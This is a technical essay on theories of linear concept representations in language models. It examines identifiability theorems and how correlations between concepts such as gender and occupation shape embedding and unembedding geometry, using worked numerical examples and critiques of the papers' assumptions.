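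But the first two entries are the same in both versions. Marconato and colleagues generalize this observation in a theorem that doesn't require the diversity condition or equal dimensions. They define a model's effective complexity as the number of dimensions that contribute to the inner products between embeddings and differences of unembeddings. Two models over the same vocabulary make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and an invertible linear map connects the parts that contribute. The predictions don't constrain the other parts, which may be nonlinear.

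Effective complexity is also the rank of a table of log-probability ratios, with a row for each context and a column for each token, so the probabilities alone determine it. If a language's only two concepts are gender and occupation and the table has rank 1, no optimal model has two directions in the part of its representation that it uses for prediction.

### Properties of all equivalent models or none

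Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share. For pairs of tokens, the answer takes the form of a condition on probabilities. Consider "actor" and "actress" as a pair for gender, and "engineer" and "nurse" as a pair for occupation. Within the dimensions that contribute to predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when some non-zero constant β satisfies

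log [P(nurse | x) / P(engineer | x)] = β log [P(actress | x) / P(actor | x)]

in every context x. A context such as "The hospital advertised for a" makes "nurse" much likelier than "engineer", with no proportional effect on "actress" and "actor". One exception of this kind is enough to keep the directions apart, however closely the two ratios follow each other in the rest of the text.

The same condition can also show that a concept has a single direction. The gender difference between "king" and "queen" is parallel to that between "roi" and "reine" if the two log ratios are proportional in every context. Equivalent models assign the same probabilities, so this parallelism holds in all of them or in none.

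A more general property is what the paper calls relational linearity. Take a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" and append the question "What is the written language?" The model represents the question linearly if appending it changes the embedding of any text s by one fixed rule,

f(s + question) = A f(s) + a,

where the equation needs to hold only in the dimensions that matter for the answer. If so, a linear probe can read the answer from the text's embedding before anyone asks the question. For "Is the text written in English?", for example, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are a weighted sum of the entries of f(s), plus a constant. This holds in all equivalent models or none, provided that the property involves only dimensions that contribute to predictions. Under the diversity condition, all dimensions do.

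The theorem gives no reason to expect parallel lines outside those dimensions, yet researchers often see them in plots of a model's principal components, the directions in which its vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions in the free dimensions would dominate such plots, so the distortions in real models are probably small. This may be because the models satisfy the diversity condition, or because the architecture or training algorithm favours simpler representations, but the theorem can't be used to tell which.

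### From log-linear labels to concept directions

Linear identifiability describes how models relate to one another. It doesn't show that their shared representation is linear in the concepts, since equivalent models could all be entangled in the same way. Showing that it is linear requires an assumption about the data, and Zhou and Klindt (2026) supply one in *Complete or Sparse*.

In their setting, the latent concepts form a vector z with n entries, and an invertible function turns z into the input that the network receives. The probability of each label, which for a language model is the next token, is

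P(y | z) = softmax(W\*z), evaluated at y.

The matrix W\* has a row for each label and a column for each concept. The column for gender lists how much a unit change in gender adds to each label's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so Zhou and Klindt first subtract each column's average from its entries. The network computes a representation h(z) with m entries and predicts softmax(U h(z)), where the rows of U are the unembeddings.

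Let n′ be the rank of W\*, the number of its linearly independent columns. Theorem 4.1 covers networks with m ≥ n′ (too few dimensions lead to a different result, discussed later). Every such network that minimizes the expected loss has

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\*.

Here A is a constant matrix of rank n′, and Uν(z) = 0 for every z, so ν(z) has no effect on predictions. It may be nonlinear, like the free third entry in the earlier example. In the part used for prediction, each concept's direction is its column of A. These columns are linearly independent exactly when the corresponding columns of W\* are.

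The proof begins by splitting the expected loss into two parts. One is the unpredictability of the labels given the concepts, which no network can reduce. The other is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct probabilities and the predicted ones. With enough dimensions, some linear encoder brings this divergence to zero, so every optimal network must do the same. It then predicts the correct probabilities for essentially every z that occurs. Equal probabilities mean equal log ratios, as in the earlier derivation, so for any two labels

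(u_y − u_y₀) · h(z) = (w_y − w_y₀) · z,

where u and w are rows of U and W\*. The right-hand side is linear in z, so the part of h(z) that these differences can detect must be linear in z as well.

### Why correlation does not move the optimum

Zhou and Klindt assume that the map from concepts to inputs is continuous and invertible, the labels are log-linear, the network has a continuous encoder with a linear readout, and training reaches a global minimum of the expected loss (Assumption 8.1). None of these assumptions requires concepts to be independent or limits their correlation. The paper states that concepts may have any distribution when they produce the labels, rather than the reverse. Beyond these assumptions, the proof requires only that the values of z that occur span all n dimensions.

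The invented table of gender and occupation shows why the correlation has so little influence. Write D(G, O) for the divergence between correct and predicted probabilities for one combination. The avoidable part of the expected loss is

0.45 D(0,0) + 0.05 D(1,0) + 0.05 D(0,1) + 0.45 D(1,1).

Divergences are never negative, so the sum is zero only if all four are zero. A stronger correlation makes the two middle weights smaller, but as long as they are positive, the optimal network must still predict correctly for female engineers and male nurses.

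To put numbers on this, suppose that there are four possible next tokens, with these logits:

| Token | Logit |
|---|---|
| she | 2G − 1 |
| he | 1 − 2G |
| ward | 2O − 1 |
| site | 1 − 2O |

Gender affects only the pronouns, and occupation affects only the workplaces. A network that stores just G + O can still predict perfectly for male engineers and female nurses. But G + O is the same for female engineers and male nurses, so the network has to make the same predictions for both. The best it can do is give each token 25%, when the correct probabilities are 44% for two of the tokens and 6% for the other two. This raises the loss by 0.33 nats (units of natural logarithm) for each such person.

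At a correlation of 0.8, these people are 10% of the data, and merging raises the average loss by 0.033. At 0.98, they are 1% of the data, and merging raises it by 0.0033. The increase reaches zero only at a correlation of 1, where the only values of z = (2G − 1, 2O − 1) are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). These lie on one line and do not span two dimensions, so the theorem does not apply.

The softmax objective does not model how concepts are distributed, unlike the objective of a VAE with a factorized prior. The distribution only determines how much each error is weighted, which changes how much merging concepts increases the loss but not where the loss is lowest.

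Zhou and Klindt tested dependence among five latents in a small network. A linear regression on the representation recovered 0.995 of the variation in the true latents in the reference condition, and 0.971 when the latents had a correlation of 0.5 within each class. The drop may not be due to the correlation itself. In that experiment the class determines the distribution of the latents, and adding dependence the way they did also makes the log-odds between classes nonlinear in the latents, which breaks the assumption of log-linear labels.

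### Concepts with the same effect on the output

According to Theorem 4.1, what does merge two concepts is having proportional effects on every logit. Suppose that the next token is one of four adjectives, and that the texts describe women and nurses in the same stereotyped words:

| Token | Effect of being a woman | Effect of being a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| gentle | 1 | 2 |
| patient | 0.5 | 1 |
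| tough | −1 | −2 |
| blunt | −0.5 | −1 |

The occupation column is twice the gender column, so W\* has rank 1 and the logits depend on the person only through G + 2O. In the part of the representation used for prediction, every optimal network has

Az = (G + 2O) a

for some vector a. Gender moves it along a and occupation moves it along 2a, so the concepts have entangled directions. The four combinations lie on one line at 0 (male engineer), 1 (female engineer), 2 (male nurse) and 3 (female nurse) times a. A threshold at 1.5 still gives the occupation. No threshold gives the gender, which alternates along the line. The term ν(z) might keep a separate record of gender, but nothing in the objective requires it to.

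The correlation between gender and occupation does not affect this result. The same merging occurs even if exactly half of the nurses and half of the engineers are women. In the earlier example, the pronouns and workplaces require two directions even at a correlation of 0.98.

| Correlation in the training data | Different effects on the logits | Proportional effects on the logits |
|---|---|---|
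| 0 | two directions | one direction |
| 0.8 | two directions | one direction |
| 1, with only two combinations | undetermined | one direction is enough |

Concepts that often occur together in the inputs don't necessarily have the same effect on the next token. The two properties are easy to confuse because stereotyped text tends to have both. If most nurses in a dataset are women, for example, the text may also describe nurses and women in similar words. Only the similar wording can make W\* lose rank, not the correlation between being a nurse and being a woman.

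Effects are always proportional when there are only two labels. Suppose a network learns only to approve or reject loan applications. After the averages are subtracted, every column of W\* is a multiple of (1, −1). Income, age and employment therefore all share one direction in the part used for prediction, which is the direction of the log-odds of approval. More generally, K labels allow at most K − 1 linearly independent concept directions.

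In a language model with a large vocabulary, two concepts are very unlikely to have exactly proportional effects on every token. Adding "he" and "she" to the four adjectives is enough to separate gender from occupation, if the pronouns' logits depend on gender alone. The optimum then has two directions, but if gender shifts those logits by a small amount ε, ignoring the shift raises the loss only by order ε².

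### Where real training departs from the theorems

All these results describe networks that have reached the minimum of the expected loss over the whole data distribution. A finite dataset may contain no texts about male nurses, even if such texts have positive probability. Training may also stop long before an extra loss of 0.0033 nats has much effect on the weights.

A model may not be able to fit the true distribution exactly, even with unlimited data and training. Marconato and colleagues note that a representation of fixed size may be unable to reproduce the true probabilities, and that possibly no finite size could. They add that a softmax gives every token a positive probability, while some sequences presumably never occur in real text. A logit would have to go to minus infinity to match a probability of zero, so there is no optimal set of finite weights to which the theorem could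 apply.

The assumption of log-linear labels is strong. If gender is an entry of z, changing it must shift the log-odds of "she" against "he" by the same amount in every context. But in a text about a nurse and her brother, the nurse's gender affects the next pronoun only if that pronoun refers to her. A latent that fits the assumption would be something like the gender of the person mentioned next, which is not quite what a researcher would mean by gender.

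Some tokens also depend on combinations of concepts. "Matron", as a title for a senior nurse, is likely only if the person is both a nurse and a woman. Its logit therefore contains a term in G × O, and the theorem applies only if z includes G × O as a third entry. If the three columns are linearly independent, every optimal network has a direction for the product, so the effect of changing gender depends on occupation. This would be entanglement by the definition used here, and it too could occur without correlation in the data.

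Even when all the assumptions hold, the equation UA = W\* determines A only up to a linear map. The theorem therefore establishes that directions are independent, but it does not determine the angles between them or which direction belongs to which concept.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the input reveals all the concepts, because the map from z to the input is invertible. Many contexts leave some of them open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" does for gender. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption for discrete concepts, which may depend on one another in any way. They show that, under the diversity condition and some further assumptions, the embedding is approximately

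f(x) ≈ A [log P(c | x)] + b,

where the bracket contains one entry for every possible combination c of concept values. One of the further assumptions is that the context and the next token together almost determine the concepts. The embedding is then linear in the logarithms of the probabilities that a reader would give to each combination after seeing the context. Those probabilities do depend on correlations in the training data, because a text that mentions a nurse without giving a gender makes it likelier that the person is a woman.

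## How correlation enters models of next-token prediction with latent concepts

The correlation between gender and occupation helps to predict the next pronoun when the text doesn't specify the person's gender. After "The nurse picked up", for example, the probability of "her" depends on what fraction of the nurses in the training data are women. If the text has already identified the nurse as a woman, the correlation no longer helps. Zhou and Klindt's theorem does not cover contexts that leave a concept unspecified. Two other models of text do, and they differ in how much a single token reveals about the latent concepts.

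### Contexts that leave concepts open

In the model of Jiang and colleagues, the binary latent concepts form a Markov random field, a graph in which each concept is independent of all the others once the values of its neighbours are known. Correlated concepts such as gender and occupation can be neighbours, while fully independent concepts have none.

A context can specify either value of a concept or leave the concept unspecified, so gender and occupation give nine kinds of context. For example, (1, ?) is any text about a woman whose occupation is unspecified, and (?, ?) is a text that specifies neither concept. The specified concepts affect the others only through correlations in the training data, so after (?, 1), a text about a nurse of unspecified gender, the probability that the nurse is a woman is 0.9.

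The next token, by contrast, determines the value of every concept, because each combination of values has its own token. Predicting the token therefore means predicting the combination. "King" and "queen" come close to this for gender and royalty. For gender and occupation, we have to imagine a language with one word for each of the four combinations. The unembeddings of these words are g(0,0), g(1,0), g(0,1) and g(1,1).

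### When log-odds make differences parallel

Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues gives a condition under which gender has one direction among the unembeddings. Take any context that leaves gender open and any two tokens that differ only in gender. The condition is that the model's log-odds between these tokens always equal

log [P(G = 1) / P(G = 0)],

whatever the context and whatever the occupation. The differences g(1, O) − g(0, O) are then parallel for all values of O, once they are projected onto the space spanned by the embeddings of contexts that leave gender open.

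The proof uses the fact that, in a softmax model, these log-odds are the inner product of the context's embedding with the difference g(1, O) − g(0, O). Under the condition, this inner product is the same for nurses as for engineers in every context that leaves gender open. A vector's inner products with a set of vectors determine its projection onto their span, so the differences for nurses and engineers have the same projection onto the span of those contexts' embeddings.

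Independent concepts satisfy the condition. If P(G, O) = P(G) P(O), the factor P(O) cancels from the odds, and learning someone's occupation doesn't change the odds of gender. This argument has a small gap, because in a context about an engineer, both tokens for nurses have a true probability of zero, so the data don't determine the odds between them. The theorem assumes the model gives these tokens the right odds anyway.

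The projection also leaves out the contexts that fix gender, where one token of each pair is impossible and the log-odds are infinite. These contexts most require the model to distinguish men from women. If half of the people are women, the constant in the condition is log 1 = 0, so the projected differences are zero vectors and have no direction. The theorem then shows only that the part of the gender difference it covers does not vary with occupation.

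### The interaction term

For correlated concepts, the condition usually fails. For example, in the context (?, ?), using the table's joint probabilities for G and O, the odds of a woman among nurses are 0.45 to 0.05, so the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. Among engineers the log-odds are −2.20, but Theorem 3 requires both values to be zero.

The gap between the two log-odds, ln 9 − (−ln 9) = ln 81, or about 4.39, is the interaction term. It is the part of the joint log-probability that no sum of a gender part and an occupation part can reproduce:

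ln P(G, O) = ln 0.45 − (ln 9) G − (ln 9) O + (ln 81) G × O.

The interaction term is zero when the concepts are independent. At a correlation of 0.98 it is 2 ln 99, or about 9.19, and it grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

In this example, the correlation rules out a single gender direction among the unembeddings. The embedding of (?, ?) must have a positive inner product with the gender difference for nurses and a negative one with the gender difference for engineers. These two differences cannot point the same way, so a model that predicts correctly in this context has entangled unembeddings.

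An appendix of the same paper gives a weaker result for dependent concepts. The result covers only contexts that leave gender open but fix all its neighbours in the graph, and it assumes that the log-odds of gender then depend only on the neighbours' values. If gender has n neighbours, its projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. This space is a single direction with no neighbours, as in Theorem 3, at most a plane with one neighbour, and up to 1,024 dimensions with ten. Jiang and colleagues connect this with an earlier observation that truthfulness takes up several dimensions in a language model.

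The bound is uninformative for the example, because only the contexts (?, 0) and (?, 1) qualify and two embeddings span at most two dimensions anyway. With more concepts, the assumption behind the bound becomes a problem. Taken literally, it applies even to tokens that contradict the context, and it gives all tokens the same log-odds in a given context. By the argument for Theorem 3, the projected differences would then all be equal, a much stronger result than the stated bound. The data support the assumption only for tokens that agree with the context.

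Matching log-odds therefore explain little about correlated concepts. Jiang and colleagues look for the rest of the explanation in gradient descent.

### From predictions to the probabilities of combinations

Liu and colleagues do not assume that a token reveals every concept, or that a context either fixes a concept or gives no direct evidence about it. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns embeddings rather than unembeddings. It is the source of the earlier formula

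f(x) ≈ A [log P(c | x)] + b.

Its derivation shows what the matrix A contains.

1. The model assumes that the context and the next token y are independent once the concepts are known. Bayes' rule then gives, for every combination c, log P(y | x) = log P(c | x) + log P(y | c) − log P(c | x, y).
2. Average both sides over c, weighting each combination by P(c | y). The left-hand side does not depend on c, so it stays the same.
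3. Subtract the same equation for a reference token y₀. In a softmax model the left-hand side becomes f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). The right-hand side becomes the sum over c of [P(c | y) − P(c | y₀)] log P(c | x), plus a constant, minus a remainder.
4. Do this for as many tokens as the embedding has dimensions. If the differences between their unembeddings are linearly independent, which is the diversity condition again, the equations can be solved for f(x).

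Each row of A is therefore a mixture of the weights P(c | y) − P(c | y₀), which measure how much more probable the combination c is given token y than given token y₀. The remainder is the difference between the average of log P(c | x, y) for y and the corresponding average for y₀.

If every token reveals all the concepts, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues, the remainder is zero because each average has only one term, the logarithm of 1. The formula is then exact, as long as the context gives every combination a positive probability.

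### Conditions for the approximation

In ordinary text, determining the concepts may require both the context and the token. Liu and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with ε, the probability that the most likely combination of concepts is wrong given both. If ε is small, the mapping from concepts to text is approximately invertible.

A small ε does not make the remainder small by itself. The unlikely combinations now have probabilities close to zero, and their logarithms are large negative numbers. Two more conditions make these large numbers cancel when one token's average is subtracted from another's:

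- The total variation distance between P(c | y) and P(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, must shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. Seen without its context, each of the tokens used in the proof must say almost the same about the concepts.
- Under the coverage condition, log P(c | x, y) and log P(c | x, y₀) may differ by at most δ for any combination, and δ must go to zero.

The remainder is then at most about 2 TV |log ε| + δ, where TV is the total variation distance. Liu and colleagues argue that the first condition is plausible because a token usually reflects only a few concepts and each concept can give rise to many tokens, but they acknowledge that it is hard to verify.

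The coverage condition seems to me the more doubtful one.

 By Bayes' rule, the difference it restricts is

log [P(y | c) / P(y₀ | c)] − log [P(y | x) / P(y₀ | x)],

and the second part is the same for every combination. A small δ therefore means that the odds between the two tokens hardly depend on the concepts. "She" and "he" fail this test badly. If "she" is nine times as likely as "he" for a woman and one ninth as likely for a man, δ is at least ln 9, or 2.20. As δ and the total variation distance go to zero, the weights in A shrink as well, so the part of the formula that the theorem keeps becomes small together with the part it drops. The proof does not establish that the linear part dominates.

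The formula is thus exact when tokens fully reveal the latent concepts, and otherwise closer to a hypothesis that needs testing. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) extends it by deriving a similar relation between embeddings and log-probabilities of concepts, also with a relaxed form of invertibility, and uses this relation to extract concepts from language models.

### Tests on simulated data and language models

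Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data. They generated binary concepts from random causal graphs, turned them into binary observations, and trained a small network to predict one hidden observation from the others. They then tested how accurately logistic regression could recover the concepts from the network's representation. With three concepts in a chain, accuracy rose as the number of observations increased, which brings the data closer to invertibility. With four to eight concepts, the results were consistent across sparse and dense graphs.

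These simulations include dependent concepts, but not strongly correlated ones. All the conditional probabilities are between 0.2 and 0.8, which limits the correlation between any two concepts to 0.6. Classification accuracy measures only whether a concept is linearly decodable, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "separable".

The tests on language models used the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had compiled, such as male to female, verb to past tense and English to French, with between 4 and 228 word pairs each. For each concept, the team computed a direction from the differences between paired words, and separately trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides of each pair. According to a corollary of the theorem, each classifier's weights should align with the direction of its own concept and not with the others. The matrix of normalized inner products between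 classifier weights and concept directions should therefore be close to the identity.

Models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families showed roughly this result. Because the same word pairs had produced both the directions and the classifiers, a second test on Pythia and Llama 2 used half of the pairs for the directions and the other half for the classifiers, and compared the outcome with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The alignment on the diagonal remained.

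The off-diagonal values are weaker evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway, and the 27 concepts were not chosen for being correlated in the training text. The test also does not check whether embeddings are linear in log-probabilities, the theorem's distinctive claim.

Liu and colleagues addressed dependence between concepts more directly. Because concepts in text depend on one another, they added a component to a sparse autoencoder that encourages its features to share a low-dimensional structure. For each concept, they then measured the correlation between the best-matching feature and the output of a linear classifier. The average correlation on Pythia-1.4B was 0.752 with the new component and 0.742 for a similar autoencoder without it. On Pythia-2.8B, the averages were 0.771 and 0.762. These gains are no larger than the variation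 between training runs.

### Why separate evidence leaves embeddings additive

We can use the formula for embeddings to derive how a correlation in the training data affects them. The derivation below appears in neither paper. It assumes one token for each combination, so that the formula is exact.

Suppose that a context gives separate evidence about gender and occupation, in the sense that

log P(x | G, O) = r(x) + s(x) G + t(x) O.

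Here s(x) is the logarithm of how much likelier the text is if the person is a woman than if the person is a man in the same occupation, and t(x) does the same for nurses and engineers. A mention of a dress might raise s, and a mention of night shifts might raise t. Adding the log-probabilities from the table gives

log P(G, O | x) = k(x) + [s(x) − ln 9] G + [t(x) − ln 9] O + (ln 81) G × O,

where k(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The context changes the coefficients of G and O, but the interaction term stays at ln 81, its value before any evidence.

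Now multiply by A. The term k(x) is the same for all four combinations, and A removes it, because the weights in each row are differences between two probability distributions and sum to zero. The interaction term is the same for all contexts, so it becomes part of a constant vector f₀, together with the two terms in ln 9. What remains is

f(x) = f₀ + s(x) u + t(x) v.

Evidence about gender moves the embedding along u regardless of the evidence about occupation, and evidence about occupation moves it along v. With one token per combination, u and v are linearly independent, so the embeddings have separable directions whether the correlation is 0.8 or 0.98. The derivation fails at a correlation of 1 because two of the log-probabilities are minus infinity.

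The same argument works for more concepts. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations and may be correlated in complicated ways. But if each context gives separate evidence about each concept, all the interaction terms are constant and the embeddings vary along only ten directions.

Liu and colleagues also derive one direction per concept, but from contexts that almost settle all the concepts. They argue that the joint probability in these contexts is nearly a product of one probability per concept. This is true of the probabilities but not of their logarithms. Suppose the evidence favours a woman by 1,000 to 1 and a nurse by 1,000 to 1. The probability of a male engineer is then about one in a million, roughly 80 times the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of that factor is close to ln 81, so the interaction term remains. Their conclusion still holds for separate evidence,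 because a constant cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another.

### Evidence about the combination

Some contexts bear on gender and occupation jointly. "The staff called the newcomer Matron" makes a female nurse much likelier, but does not help to decide among the other three combinations. The evidence then includes a term q(x) G × O, and the embedding becomes

f(x) = f₀ + s(x) u + t(x) v + q(x) w.

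The third coordinate, q(x), measures how far the context has moved the interaction term from its starting value. If typical cues to gender differ between nurses and engineers, changing a nurse's gender moves the embedding partly along w, while changing an engineer's gender may not. Gender then has entangled directions. As in the earlier example with "Matron" as a next token, this can happen without any correlation in the training data.

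### Where the constant interaction goes

With separate evidence, the correlation disappears from the differences between embeddings, but the model still needs it to predict correctly. A concrete solution shows where it goes. Let the embedding be

f(x) = (s(x), t(x), 1),

and give the four tokens these unembeddings:

| Token for | Unembedding |
|---|---|
| male engineer | (0, 0, 0) |
| female engineer | (1, 0, −2.20) |
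| male nurse | (0, 1, −2.20) |
| female nurse | (1, 1, 0) |

The inner products equal the log-probabilities, apart from the term that cancels in the softmax. The gender difference between unembeddings is (1, 0, −2.20) for engineers and (1, 0, 2.20) for nurses. These vectors are 131 degrees apart, and no invertible linear map can make them parallel.

The model therefore has separable directions among its embeddings but entangled directions among its unembeddings. The entanglement comes entirely from the third entry of the unembeddings. This entry is multiplied by the constant 1 in every embedding, so it raises or lowers each token's logit by a fixed amount. If the softmax layer had a separate bias for each token, the bias could replace the third entry. The unembeddings would then be (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are additive.

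### Reading one concept from the embedding

Even with additive embeddings, the overall log-odds of gender are not a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. To find them, add up the probabilities of the two combinations with a woman, divide by the sum for the two with a man, and take the logarithm:

log [P(woman | x) / P(man | x)] = s + ln [(1 + 9eᵗ) / (9 + eᵗ)].

The second term is the contribution of evidence about occupation.

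| Evidence for a nurse, t | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the log-odds of a woman | −2.05 | −1.42 | 0 | 1.42 | 2.05 |

When the evidence about occupation is near zero, each unit of evidence that the person is a nurse adds about 0.8 to the log-odds that the person is a woman. These log-odds level off at ln 9, or 2.20, because a person known to be a nurse still has a one in ten chance of being a man. No linear classifier can reproduce this curve exactly.

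A classifier trained to predict gender from such embeddings will still give some weight to t, because occupation helps predict gender. Another weighted sum gives s alone, which is the evidence about gender with occupation held fixed, so the classifier's weight on t does not show that the network has merged the two concepts.

### Tokens that reveal only some concepts

The additive result depends on a token for every combination of concept values. This is the least realistic assumption in the model of Jiang and colleagues, who adopt it for simplicity and note that it may fail in real language models. Twenty binary concepts would require more than a million tokens. Real tokens can also leave some concepts unspecified, as "she" indicates gender but not occupation.

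The earlier example, in which gender affects only "she" and "he" and occupation only "ward" and "site", shows what changes. Compare a context that settles that the person is a man with one that settles that the person is a woman:

| Occupation in both contexts | Change in log [P(she) / P(he)] | Change in log [P(ward) / P(site)] |
|---|---|---|
| known | 4 | 0 |
| open, correlation 0 | 4 | 0 |
| open, correlation 0.8 | 4 | 2.83 |

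When gender and occupation are correlated and the context doesn't give a person's occupation, changing the person from a man to a woman changes the predicted pronouns and also makes it more likely that the person is a nurse, which raises the probability of "ward". The difference between the two context embeddings therefore has to change the predictions for both pronouns and workplace. When the context gives the occupation, the same change affects only the pronouns. The embedding differences in these two cases have different directions, even though the contexts in each pair differ only in what they say about gender.

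With one token per combination, both steps would be along u. They differ here because the probability of "ward" is a sum over female nurses, male nurses and the engineers of both sexes, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. A correlation in the training data can therefore change the geometry of the embeddings. The error from subtracting class means depends on which examples a researcher averages, but this effect does not. Counterfactual pairs remove it only if both contexts in the pair also determine the other concept.

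## What gradient descent adds

When gender and occupation are correlated, a model that predicts every next token correctly cannot have a single gender direction among its unembeddings. Yet in simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2024), the unembedding differences for each concept were almost parallel even though the concepts depended on one another. The dependency graphs and probabilities were drawn at random, so there was no reason to expect the log-odds condition of their Theorem 3 to hold. They therefore looked for an explanation in implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to pick one kind of solution among many that fit equally well.

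### A classification problem inside next-token prediction

The explanation starts from the contexts that Theorem 3 leaves out, those that settle the concept in question. Let f(1, ?) be the embedding of a context about a woman of unknown occupation, and f(0, ?) that of a context about a man of unknown occupation. Every combination of concepts still has its own token, and Δ = g(1, O) − g(0, O) is the gender difference for occupation O. The model's odds of getting the gender wrong are

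P(0, O | woman) / P(1, O | woman) = exp(−Δ · f(1, ?))

P(1, O | man) / P(0, O | man) = exp(Δ · f(0, ?)).

Both ratios should be zero, so training pushes Δ · f(1, ?) towards plus infinity and Δ · f(0, ?) towards minus infinity. This is a binary classification problem, in which Δ is the weight vector of a linear classifier that has to separate contexts about women from contexts about men. Each occupation has its own classification problem, with the same two embeddings as examples.

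Zero probabilities have a large effect because no finite vectors can produce them, whereas odds of nine to one require an inner product of only 2.20. Jiang and colleagues derive a lower bound for near-zero probabilities. Applied to the example with a correlation of 0.8, it shows that the inner product of the nurses' gender difference with f(1, ?) − f(0, ?) must exceed 11.4 if every predicted probability is within 0.001 of the correct value, and 16 if every one is within 0.0001. Tokens that the context rules out therefore have more influence on Δ than the odds between tokens that remain possible.

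### Convergence to the maximum margin

Many vectors separate two examples. Theorem 4 of Jiang and colleagues says which one gradient descent approaches when the embeddings are fixed and the loss is

Σ [exp(−Δ · f(1, ?)) + exp(Δ · f(0, ?))], where the sum runs over the occupations, each with its own Δ.

The proof uses a 2018 theorem by Soudry and colleagues. When a linear classifier can separate the examples, gradient descent on such a loss makes the weight vector longer and longer, while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest vector that satisfies

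Δ · f(1, ?) ≥ 1 and −Δ · f(0, ?) ≥ 1.

The solution depends only on the two embeddings, which are the same for engineers and nurses. The gender differences for the two occupations therefore converge to the same direction, and the cosine of the angle between them goes to 1. Their starting values don't matter in the limit, because whatever remains of them becomes negligible beside the growing length. (The theorem asks only that the two embeddings differ. Strictly, they must also not point the same way, or no vector could separate them.)

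Soudry's theorem applies when predictions are linear in the weights being trained, which is why Theorem 4 holds the embeddings fixed. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) also applies Soudry's theorem to a simplified transformer whose output is linear in its weights.

### What happens to the correlation

The loss in Theorem 4 contains no probabilities, so a correlation between gender and occupation cannot affect it. Real training minimizes cross-entropy, where the correlation does have an effect. We can estimate it with a short calculation that does not come from the paper. In a context about a woman, the predicted probability of the token for a male nurse is that of the token for a female nurse times exp(−Δ · f(1, ?)). Near the optimum, the extra loss from impossible tokens is therefore about

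Σ P(O | woman) exp(−Δ · f(1, ?)).

The correlation determines the weights. When the correlation is 0.8, the weight for nurses is 0.9 in contexts about women and 0.1 in contexts about men, and the weights for engineers are reversed.

Now let f(1, ?) = (1, 1), f(0, ?) = (−1, 1) and Δ = (p, q). The nurses' part of the loss is

0.9 exp(−p − q) + 0.1 exp(−p + q).

The best value of q is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10, whatever p is. For engineers it is −1.10. No value of p minimizes the loss, so p grows for as long as training continues. The correlation therefore adds a sideways part of fixed size to each gender difference, while the part the two differences share keeps growing. The table gives the angle between the two differences.

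| Shared part p | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46° | 95° | 133° |
| 5 | 10° | 25° | 49° |
| 10 | 5° | 13° | 26° |
| 20 | 2° | 6° | 13° |

Every column goes to zero, so a correlation below 1 slows gradient descent but does not change the direction it approaches. Because p grows at a rate proportional to exp(−p), raising it from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5. At any finite time, the gender direction still depends slightly on occupation. The unembeddings therefore stay entangled, as the interaction term requires, but the angle can become too small to notice.

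### When the embeddings train as well

A real model trains its embeddings along with its unembeddings. Jiang and colleagues first study two vectors u and v with the loss L = exp(−u · v). A step of gradient descent with learning rate η adds ηLv to u and ηLu to v. This multiplies the sum u + v by 1 + ηL and the difference u − v by 1 − ηL. The sum grows without limit while the difference stays bounded, so both vectors end up pointing in the direction of their sum, unless that sum starts at zero.

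Theorem 5 applies this idea to the classification problem. It assumes that the gender differences and the two embeddings start out orthogonal to one another and equal in length. Gradient descent then makes the gender differences parallel to one another and to f(1, ?) − f(0, ?), so gender has the same direction among embeddings as among unembeddings. Jiang and colleagues call this a matched representation. They note that random vectors in many dimensions nearly satisfy the starting condition, and that the result held in their simulations without it.

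The proof relies on a symmetry in which all the gender differences receive the same update at every step. A correlation that gave them unequal weights would break this symmetry. Theorem 5 therefore does not cover correlated concepts, although the calculation with fixed embeddings suggests that its conclusion may still hold for them.

Both theorems also deal with one concept at a time. They give gender a direction and occupation a direction, but don't show that the two differ. If contexts about women had the same embeddings as contexts about nurses, and contexts about men had the same embeddings as contexts about engineers, both theorems could hold with gender and occupation sharing one direction. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, each kind of context has its own freely trained vector, so the embeddings are unlikely to coincide. But a transformer computes embeddings from the text, and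 stereotyped texts about women and nurses may use much the same words.

### Why the variety of contexts matters

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the effect of training on several concepts with an example that has three binary concepts and eight tokens, one for each combination of values. If training includes only contexts about the first concept, the unembeddings form two clusters, one for each of its values. If training includes contexts about the first two concepts, the unembeddings form four clusters, but the direction of the second concept depends on the value of the first. The unembedding difference g(1,1,0) − g(1,0,0) is parallel to g(1,1,1) − g(1,0,1) but not to g(0,1,0) − g(0,0,0). Training on a larger set of contexts removes this dependence.

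A small geometric example, again not from the paper, suggests why. Write gender and occupation as G and O with values −1 and 1, and place the four clusters at

(aG, bO, cGO).

The third entry depends on the combination. The cosine between the gender differences for the two occupations is then

(a² − c²) / (a² + c²).

If every context determines both concepts, training treats the four combinations as unrelated classes, with no pressure to put any two closer together than the others. With equal separation, a = b = c and the cosine is zero, so the gender direction for engineers is perpendicular to the one for nurses. A context that determines only the gender allows both tokens for women, so training on it pushes them away from both tokens for men. This favours a larger value of a. With a = 3c, the cosine is 0.8.

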